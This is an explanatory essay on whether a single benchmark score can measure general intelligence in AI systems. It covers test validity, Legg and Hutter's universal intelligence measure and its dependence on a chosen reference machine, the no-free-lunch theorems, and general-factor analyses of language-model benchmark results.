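# Can a single benchmark score measure general machine intelligence?

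## Benchmark scores and the question asked of them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many readers take the results as a ranking of intelligence, and developers encourage them to. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced its new model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" means, roughly, that it does what people intend). As evidence, the company listed scores including 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

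Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, combines such results into a single number, its Intelligence Index. According to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, two points above its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol. But on the company's separate index for coding agents, the new Astra did no better than the old one, and the new Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor. Calling the new Sol more intelligent than the old one means relying on the Intelligence Index and setting the coding result aside. What would have to be true for a two-point gain on that index to show greater intelligence?

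### From tasks to a number

Benchmark makers start with a property they want to measure and choose tasks to represent it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024, examining each one's property, tasks and scoring rule, and the claim its makers drew. One of their examples, GSM8K, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses grade-school word problems and gives credit for an answer if it exactly matches the correct one.

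The problems in such a set are a sample from a much larger range, called the task distribution, and the score is meant to represent performance across that range. Benchmark makers choose the sample in different ways. In the review, 55.2% at least partly picked tasks to cover a range they had defined, 17.1% drew some at random from such a range, and 12.3% used only readily available datasets. Convenient datasets can be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues point out that exam problems for students without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

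Next, testers have to run the model. A language model on its own only turns input into output, so they wrap it in a harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The harness is part of the test setup, which is everything around the model in a test, including the prompt, tools, memory, and limits on time and spending. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these details for each of the nine task sets in the Intelligence Index. In one set, made up of 91 tasks from simulated office projects, the model works on a sealed computer with no internet, runs code through a single tool, and has at most 500 turns. Another set, on automating business software, allows 50 turns. The same model might produce different work if it had a different turn limit or access to the internet.

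Then a judge, which can be a person, a crowd, a program or another model, decides whether each answer is good. Bean and colleagues found that the most common method by far was exact matching against a correct answer, which a program can do. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used it for at least some tasks, while 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching suits arithmetic but not a market analysis. For the office projects, Artificial Analysis has models from three companies check each submission against written criteria and compare pairs of submissions for quality of analysis and presentation. A program marks the business software tasks and gives zero for a whole task if the model broke something it had to leave intact. Somebody chose that penalty, and a milder one would have given the same work a different score.

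The last step is combining results into one score. The Intelligence Index gives a quarter of its weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Even the score on a single benchmark is usually an average over different kinds of questions. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complained in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that many developers publish only that average, without showing which kinds of questions the model got wrong.

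For a simple benchmark, the whole procedure fits in one line:

$$S(m;\,T,E,J,w)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\cdot\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t\in T_i}J\big(t,\,m_E(t)\big)$$

*m* is the model and *T* is the set of tasks, sorted into *k* groups with *n<sub>i</sub>* tasks in group *i*. *E* is the test setup, and *m<sub>E</sub>(t)* is the model's answer to task *t* under that setup. *J* is the judge's mark for that answer. The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1 and set how much each group counts. Real indices can be more complicated, for example when marks depend on how other models did, but the model is still one of five inputs. A ranking shows *m* beside *S*, with the other four inputs described in the methodology notes.

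### The same results, two winners

An invented example shows how much one of those inputs can do. Two models have taken the same tasks, in the same setup, before the same judge, with these average marks:

| Task group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 | 50 |
| Group 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Group 3 | 30 | 80 |

With equal weights, model B leads model A by 63.3 to 60. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A leads by 69 to 59, even though the models, their answers and their marks are unchanged.

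A's lead over B is 40*w*<sub>1</sub> − 50*w*<sub>3</sub>, so A comes first whenever group 1 has more than 1.25 times the weight of group 3. The models tie in group 2, so its weight affects the order only through how much it leaves for the other groups. If one model had led in all three groups, it would have come first under any positive weights.

Even equal weights depend on how someone sorted the tasks into groups. Suppose group 1 contains two kinds of task, and a second tester lists them as separate groups. If each model scores the same on both halves as it did on the whole, equal weights over the resulting four groups put A ahead, 67.5 to 60.

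### Construct, reliability, validity

People who design examinations and psychological tests have long faced questions like whether any of these totals measures general intelligence, and their vocabulary helps. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. In these terms, general intelligence is the construct, and the question is whether a score such as 63.3 measures it.

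Reliability is the consistency of scores when testers repeat the procedure. If a model scored 60 on one run, 48 on the next and 71 on a third, testers would have no stable score to interpret. Artificial Analysis runs some of its task sets three or five times for each model and others only once. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, so readers of the rest could not tell a real gap between two models from noise.

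A reliable test gives consistent scores, but those scores may not measure what its users want to know. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. It is therefore a property of the claim someone makes from a score, and the same score can support a narrow claim but not a broad one. For example, a high score on GSM8K is decent evidence that a model can solve grade-school math word problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons well in general.

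The NCME glossary lists two ways an interpretation of scores can go wrong. First, a test may leave out important parts of the construct. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. This is a gap in an index that its makers call a "synthesis of overall language model intelligence", though it would not be a fault in an index of English text work. Second, scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a set output format, and a model that reasons correctly can still lose the mark for formatting.

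Many benchmark makers never make this argument. About 78% of the reviewed articles defined the property they were testing, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

### Three meanings of "measures"

"This score measures general intelligence" can be a claim about the past, the future, or the model itself, and each claim needs different evidence.

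On the weakest interpretation, the score only summarizes past results. B's 63.3 is then the average of the three marks in the table under equal weights, and it can be wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong. B's 59 under the other weights is just as correct. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe this kind of quantity using the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A raise in salary changes a person's status, but nobody supposes that an earlier change in status caused the raise. Status is made up of its indicators, and the researcher chooses their weights to suit a purpose.

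Most buyers want the score to predict performance as well as summarize it. If B has the higher score, B should do better on tasks that nobody has tried yet. New tasks can show this claim to be false, but it is incomplete until somebody names the tasks. A firm whose work resembles group 1 would choose the wrong model if it relied on the equal-weights total. A score can predict performance without corresponding to any single thing inside the model, just as socioeconomic status can help forecast health without existing apart from its indicators. Borsboom and colleagues repeat earlier critics' objection that somebody who treats the number purely as a tool cannot explain why it predicts, and so has little warning of when it will stop.

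The strongest claim is that the score measures a real property, as a thermometer measures temperature. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary test-takers. John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and the tester concludes that he is more intelligent. In test theory, the tester could be wrong, and the probability of that error can even be calculated. But the tester can be wrong only if John and Jane have true positions on a scale of intelligence. Likewise, if general intelligence is a real quantity and models A and B differ in it, one of the two sets of weights ranks them in the wrong order, and which one does so is a matter of fact.

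The property must also cause the scores. *The concept of validity*, a later article by the same three psychologists, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. This definition is far stricter than the glossary's, and a good statistical fit is not enough to meet it. The 2003 article cites a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions. The results perfectly fit a standard model of a single underlying ability.

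The unqualified claim that one model is more intelligent than another seems to require the most evidence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) treats such claims as a sign of intelligence realism, the view that intelligence is one universal capacity on which all systems can be compared. Launch announcements usually rest on past results, which by themselves establish only a summary of how the models performed.

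### "What the tests test"

Psychologists argued a century ago about whether a single test could measure a person's general intelligence. After the First World War, Americans were alarmed by United States Army intelligence test results that put the average adult's "mental age" at about fourteen. In *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) asked readers of the *New Republic* to imagine a committee of sporting experts told to devise a one-hour test of every man's true athletic capacity for his whole career. He thought the makers of many well-known intelligence tests were claiming at least as much for their tests.

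In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, published in the same magazine in 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote a sentence that people still quote: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it as a starting point, to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend the definition, though taken alone it reduces intelligence to a summary of test results. He thought some of that observation had already been done. People who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on others, but the separate parts of a test, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, agreed less closely with one another than whole tests did. To explain this, Boring proposed that every part draws on a "common factor", intelligence, and on some special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out when testers add the parts up.

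Boring acknowledged that there was no test of pure intelligence, because intelligence appears only through some special ability, and that the army had competent surgeons who had scored low. He also stated in passing that the special abilities must be unrelated to one another for them to cancel out. That assumption can easily fail in a collection of AI benchmarks. Two of the nine task sets in the Intelligence Index, which together carry a quarter of the total weight, have the model work at a computer's command line. If skill at the command line is a special ability, it is counted twice there instead of cancelling out.

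There are four competing views about what a general score could be based on. The first is that it could be a universal mathematical measure, in which a formula sets the weights over all possible environments so that no tester has to choose them. The second, which is closest to Boring's, is that it could be based on a general factor in the scores themselves, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks, is a single scale of this kind. The third is that people could state in advance what counts as general ability and then score systems against that standard. Google DeepMind researchers set such a standard with the graded levels that Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes. The fourth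 view belongs to those whom Oldenburg and colleagues call intelligence pluralists. They think no context-free score exists, because they see intelligence as many capacities, each tied to its context, with no common measure.

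## A measure over all possible environments

Benchmark makers choose some tasks and leave others out, so critics can always object to the choice. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to meet that objection with a measure that covers every environment a computer could simulate and uses one formula to set how much each environment counts. If it worked as intended, the ranking of two systems would not depend on anyone's opinion about which tasks matter.

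"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from existing definitions of human intelligence and reduces them to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Most of the work was defining "goals", "ability" and "wide range" mathematically.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent, which could be a program, a robot or a person at a keyboard, sends actions to an environment. The environment sends back observations and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rules for what earns reward, so this can mean winning a game or solving a puzzle.

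One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy (rule for choosing actions) is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and switches to a better guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is then:

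$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

*π* is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments *μ* whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. The term 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight, where *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity. Rewards replace the judge used in an ordinary benchmark, and a formula, rather than a committee, sets the weights.

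Some environments have to count more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They pointed out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the rule 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. A test that accepts only 10 gives credit for choosing the simpler rule. An agent that also prefers simpler rules will do well on average across environments when the simple ones carry most of the weight.

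They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. In the formula, the object is a description of the environment.

A program's length depends on the computer it is written for, which here is a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a fixed set of rules and unlimited memory, and a universal one can imitate any other, given a description of it. The universal machine chosen to define program lengths is called the reference machine.

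Each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives a weight of about one in a million. The weight equals the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A complex environment can still be easy. For example, every agent succeeds in an environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does.

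### What it has going for it

As a check, Legg and Hutter applied the formula to simple agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random misses every regularity and scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would excel at chess but almost nothing else, and chess has a tiny weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would outscore Deep Blue, because many environments have enough structure for such a table to help. A learner whose table goes back two steps would score higher still, for example in environments that reward only alternating between two actions.

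AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, sets the maximum of the scale, though no computer can run it. At every step it considers all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity and by how well they fit what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter left open where humans would rank. They thought some learning algorithms might score higher than humans, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

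The measure allows humans to score badly, which is a point in its favour. It does not require English, eyesight or schooling. Unlike an IQ, which compares a person with a population, the score does not depend on how other agents did. Because every model of computation proposed so far has turned out to have the same power, the set of computable environments does not reflect any particular culture.

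Nobody can calculate the score, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against their definition, which they compared with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they used a list of particular tests instead, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, a weakness that finite benchmarks share.

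### Two doors

Legg and Hutter acknowledged at the time that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so changing the machine changes the weights, and this can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In the most damaging result about the measure, Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect has practically no limit unless the choice of machine is restricted.

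Their simplest case is easy to picture as two doors. The agent's first action opens one of them. Behind the good door the reward is at its maximum forever, behind the bad door it is zero forever, and nothing the agent does afterwards makes any difference. Now take a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 over all environments in their old proportions. With rewards scaled so that the best possible total is 1, an agent's new score follows from its old one:

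| First action | New score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the good door | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × old score | above 0.999 |
| Opens the bad door | 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × old score | below 0.001 |

An agent with an old score of 0.9 drops to 0.0009 if it opens the bad door, while one with an old score of 0.1 rises to 0.9991 if it opens the good door. Unless an agent picks its first action at random, it cannot score between 0.001 and 0.999. Since the agents have no evidence about which door to choose, their scores depend mostly on whether they guess correctly.

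A machine like this is easy to construct. It reads the first ten bits of a program. If all ten are zeros, it runs the old machine on the rest; otherwise, it produces the two doors. Ten random bits are all zeros once in 1,024 times, so the doors get slightly more than 0.999 of the weight. The machine is still universal because it can run every program that the old one could.

AIXI is also vulnerable to this. It uses its own reference machine to compute its expectations, and the choice of that machine fixes its first action. Leike and Hutter then choose a different machine for the measure, one on which that action opens the bad door. The supposedly optimal agent scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

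They also get a bad result by leaving the measure alone and changing the machine inside AIXI. The heavily weighted environment now behaves normally while the agent follows a prescribed policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. AIXI will stick to the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from it, so it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. If the policy is terrible, AIXI scores near the bottom of the original measure.

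When the measure uses this second machine too, the prescribed policy scores close to the maximum any agent can reach. The construction works for every computable policy, including Leike and Hutter's example of doing nothing.

### Why the invariance theorem does not help

The choice of universal machine hardly matters in Kolmogorov complexity because of the invariance theorem. A program written for one universal machine will run on another if a translator is added, so an object's complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. For a large file, a few hundred extra bits are negligible. The choice has little effect on prediction either, since changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors.

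In the formula for universal intelligence, however, complexity is in the exponent, so a difference of *c* bits in length can change a weight by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>, or 1,024 for ten bits. If all complexities on two machines agree to within ten bits, an agent that scores 0.5 on one machine could have any score from about 0.0005 to 1 on the other. The two-door machine adds only ten bits to each old program, so it is consistent with the theorem but still overturns the ranking.

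Acting also differs from predicting. A predictor that starts with bad assumptions can correct itself because it sees the right answer every time, but an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. If it never opens a door, no amount of experience will correct its estimate of what is behind it. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to this lack of exploration.

Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent is better than another under every choice of weights, as a model would be if it led in every group of tasks. For any agent and any rival, some environment gives the agent high reward and the rival low reward from the point where their behaviour first differs, so their ranking always depends on the weights.

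### Possible repairs

The troublesome machines are obviously rigged, so it is natural to try to exclude them, as Markus Müller did in 2010 in an attempt that Leike and Hutter describe as remarkable but unsuccessful. His method moves at random from one universal machine to another, with a move more likely the shorter the translator between them. The long-run share of time spent on each machine was supposed to show which machines are natural, without anyone having to pick one, but the method fails because no stable distribution of those shares exists.

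Another option is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard. Even a strict limit on translator length might not exclude the two-door machine, which needs only ten bits to run the old programs.

Leike and Hutter also mention the "symmetric" weights that Legg and Joel Veness proposed in 2013, under which an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. This calibrates the scale, but fixing one agent's score does not determine how the others rank. With two possible actions, a random agent picks the good door half the time, so it already scores between 0.4995 and 0.5005 on the two-door measure.

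Computable approximations do better, though they solve a different problem. Leonid Levin's version of complexity can be calculated because it counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo used it to build the C-Test, a set of puzzles like those in IQ tests. One puzzle, with a complexity of 12, is to find the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). Each puzzle has one solution that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the test is less sensitive to the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter considered people's results intuitively reasonable, but objected that the test-taker only completes patterns and never has to act. The test therefore doesn't address the problem of the two doors, which is about acting.

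The approximations are still real tests, but their results are relative to a machine that somebody has chosen and can name. The full measure is also relative to a chosen machine. Legg and Hutter expected simple, ordinary machines to rank very capable agents in roughly the same order. The rigged examples do not refute this, but nobody has proved it, and Müller could not make "simple" and "ordinary" precise.

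New universal definitions still appear. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions before proposing another. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) is unusual in defining intelligence without a judge. It defines "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's description. A system "knows" a subject if the number of its outputs can grow without limit while its description stays the same length. A multiplication program of about 800 bits meets this condition because it can handle numbers of any size, whereas a table of products does not, because it has to grow with every new entry.

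The measure does not depend on whether outputs are correct, which Choi says makes it independent of the observer. A program that added one to every product would therefore count as knowing its subject just as well as a program that multiplied correctly. Choi accepts this kind of result and describes a system with wrong outputs as "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". As Choi concedes, the measure is also relative to a domain and a level of description, so a brain described by its synapses is a different system from the same brain described by its molecules. The measure is hard to use for ranking general intelligence because an addition program, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain all count as knowing, and specialized programs have higher densities than general-purpose ones.

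### No free lunch

Even with the machine fixed, the preference for simple environments would still need a defense. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A family of theorems also seems to show that no general preference can be better than any other.

A small example illustrates the theorems. Suppose three objects each have a label, 0 or 1. A learner sees two of the labels and has to predict the third. There are eight possible labellings, and whichever two labels the learner sees, two labellings remain, one with 0 as the third label and one with 1. If all eight are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time.

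David Wolpert proved the general version for learning in the 1990s and, with a colleague, extended it to search problems. Every algorithm performs equally well on cases it has not seen when its performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) gives the example of two scientists who test the same methods on held-out data, one adopting the best performer and the other the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well.

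Some critics concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that the theorem did not apply because they had not weighted environments equally. The condition for a tie is very strict. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that search methods tie only if all problems are equally likely and the set of problems stays the same however the values are shuffled among the inputs. They argue that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the related point that under equal weights, past cases are no evidence about new ones, which few people believe about the world they live in.

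In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels in standard image collections to a far smaller size than random labels would allow. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and gave them to networks designed for vision, which still learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Real data and neural networks seem to share a bias towards simplicity, which would explain how one kind of network can learn so many subjects.

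Wolpert's answer to such arguments is that performance depends on how well an algorithm fits the actual distribution of problems, and showing that this distribution is uneven does not show which algorithm fits it. The experiments partly address this objection because they examine both the data and the networks. However, they use datasets that people had thought worth collecting, which may not represent the actual distribution.

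The findings make broad competence in our world unsurprising, but they do not determine the weights in the formula for universal intelligence. Many different weightings favour simple environments, and these can rank two broadly capable agents differently.

### Generality relative to what?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds this dependence into the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under this definition, an agent has AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget for resources such as computing power, time and tools. To qualify, the agent must satisfy nine conditions, including succeeding on most tasks drawn from the distribution, benefiting from earlier tasks and reporting its confidence accurately. Majumdar derives a series of theorems from this definition, and they are very uneven.

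The main result, that there is no AGI independent of a distribution, follows from the definition, because a property defined relative to a distribution will naturally vary with it. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly.

Another theorem is that an agent's lowest average under any weighting of a finite list of tasks equals its score on its worst task, because the harshest weighting puts all the weight there. In the earlier example of two models with three marks each, the lowest average would be 30 for model A and 50 for model B. The theorem provides a standard that holds across all distributions, although Majumdar concludes that none can, because an agent that reaches the threshold on every task reaches it under every weighting. This standard is severe but coherent for a finite list, but no agent could meet it over all computable environments,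 since some give no reward whatever the agent does.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof requires a change bigger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If an agent may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails none, moving 5% of the weight to tasks it cannot do leaves it within the limit. Only an agent already close to the limit can stop counting as general after a tiny shift. A companion theorem on robustness has a similar flaw, because its proof works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

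The theorem about transfer has more content, though it comes from existing work in learning theory. It limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on *n* practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same distribution. With scores from 0 to 1, the limit is √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* is the amount of information the agent has retained about the particular practice tasks. If *I* is 2, the limit is 0.2 after 100 tasks and 0.02 after 10,000. A smaller *I* lowers this limit, which makes the practice results a better guide to performance on new tasks. Majumdar misreads the inequality and concludes that when *I* is small, good results in practice cannot establish broad transfer.

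Majumdar's most dramatic claim is that no program can reliably certify AGI from an agent's description, and therefore no agent can certify itself. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide a nontrivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. But the theorem applies to programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget. With a finite list of tasks, an evaluator could run the agent on each one until the budget ran out and add up the results. Rice's theorem does not rule out this procedure, though it might take a lot of computation.

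That still leaves a good checklist, because anyone who calls a system general should say for which tasks, in what proportions, by what measure of success and with what resources. Leike and Hutter provide much stronger support for relativity, because they started with a measure whose designers hoped it would need no such choices, and proved that it needed one.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about the same issue in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, treated his remarks as a challenge to the AI industry's biggest sales pitch. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence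 "complete BS"*).

LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialized. He said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves, and machines beat them easily. But robots still cannot do what any cat can. Briefly's *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?* also quotes him as saying that many animals are better than humans at some tasks. He thinks people seem general to themselves because they judge by the problems they can apprehend.

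Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. But he said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

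LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun's examples show that people are far from universal, which Hassabis did not dispute. Hassabis's claim about what a system could learn in theory is too easy to satisfy. An ordinary computer with enough memory can run any learning program, and nobody thinks the bare computer is intelligent. The claim is also equally true of every system that qualifies, so it cannot show that one is more general than another. Comparing them requires looking at what they do with limited time, memory and data, the limits Hassabis set aside.

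His remark about inventing chess is better evidence because it draws on the observed range of human abilities. Human brains evolved under different demands, yet they can cope with mathematics and aircraft design. LeCun later proposed a criterion that could take such facts into account. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he says intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training. Systems can differ in how well they do this, but the comparison still depends on which new problems they face.

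## One general factor behind the scores

The choice of new problems would matter much less if systems that did well on one kind of problem also did well on the others. Any broad collection of tests would then rank the systems in roughly the same order, and nobody would need to define intelligence before measuring it. People who base a general score on a common factor think test results do follow this pattern.

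Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, made this case for people in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He compared pupils' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and with how well they could tell apart notes of similar pitch. He used correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and near 0 if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. All of Spearman's correlations were positive. Pupils who were good at classics predictably tended to be good at French (0.83), but they also tended to be better at telling notes apart (0.66). Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

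Spearman, like Boring after him, explained the correlations between test scores by a common factor, which he called *g*, plus special abilities. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, which anyone can check.

Suppose four tests share only *g*, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the last two at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the product of these correlations is 0.3024. The first and third correlate at 0.63 and the second and fourth at 0.48, and their product is also 0.3024, because both products contain all four loadings. If the products for four real tests differ by more than chance would explain, the tests share something besides *g*.

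### Components and factors

Principal component analysis is a simpler way to get one score out of many tests. The analyst first puts every test on a common scale, with the same average and the same spread, and then searches for the weights that make the weighted totals differ as much as possible between test-takers. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win.) The resulting totals are the first principal component. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, where *r* is positive, the weights come out equal, and the component accounts for this share of the variance, or overall variation in scores:

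$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for two thirds of the variance in their scores. As the correlation falls to 0, that share falls to one third, which is what a single test contributes. Every set of scores has a first principal component, even if the tests are unrelated, so the evidence for general ability depends on the component's size, not its existence. Its weights are calculated from the data rather than set by a committee, but someone still has to choose the tests.

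A general factor usually accounts for a lower percentage of the variation in scores than a component does. The factor covers only what the tests share, while a component also includes random error and whatever is peculiar to a single test.

### 591 language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for Spearman's pattern in AI. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, which could exaggerate the correlations, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Most were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used existing benchmarks to put together 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge.

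All the tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average. For people taking a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

Some of the difference comes from the tests. Half had at least 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, and longer tests give more consistent scores. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, with nothing on spatial reasoning, short-term memory or speed. But the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which are also similar to one another, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

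Three of the 12 tests were nearly the same. They consisted of knowledge questions on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous subjects, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac had also dropped questions from some tests because scores on those questions did not rise with scores on the rest of the test. Dropping such questions is normal practice in psychology, but it makes a test more uniform than the benchmark it came from.

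The 65.6% figure also depends on a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing the data. They had expected four separate abilities with a general factor above them, but that model did not produce an interpretable result. A model with only one factor fitted the data poorly. The model they kept has a general factor, a weaker second factor for reading and knowledge, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

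Spearman's check shows why one factor was not enough. It can be applied to two language tests, HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two words completes a sentence), and two of the mathematics tests. If these four tests had only *g* in common, splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations would give about the same product however they were paired. Pairing the language tests together and the mathematics tests together gives 0.95 × 0.63, or about 0.60. Pairing each language test with a mathematics test gives only 0.29 or 0.27, depending on which goes with which. So although the general factor is large, these tests also share narrower skills.

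Ilić and Gignac call the general factor they found "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, partly because there were no spatial tests. They also draw on an earlier argument by Gignac and Eva Szodorai that an intelligence test has to be new to whoever takes it, because someone who has studied the material shows achievement instead. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so their scores may reflect "artificial achievement". A general factor could appear whether the scores reflect intelligence or achievement, and Ilić and Gignac leave open which it is.

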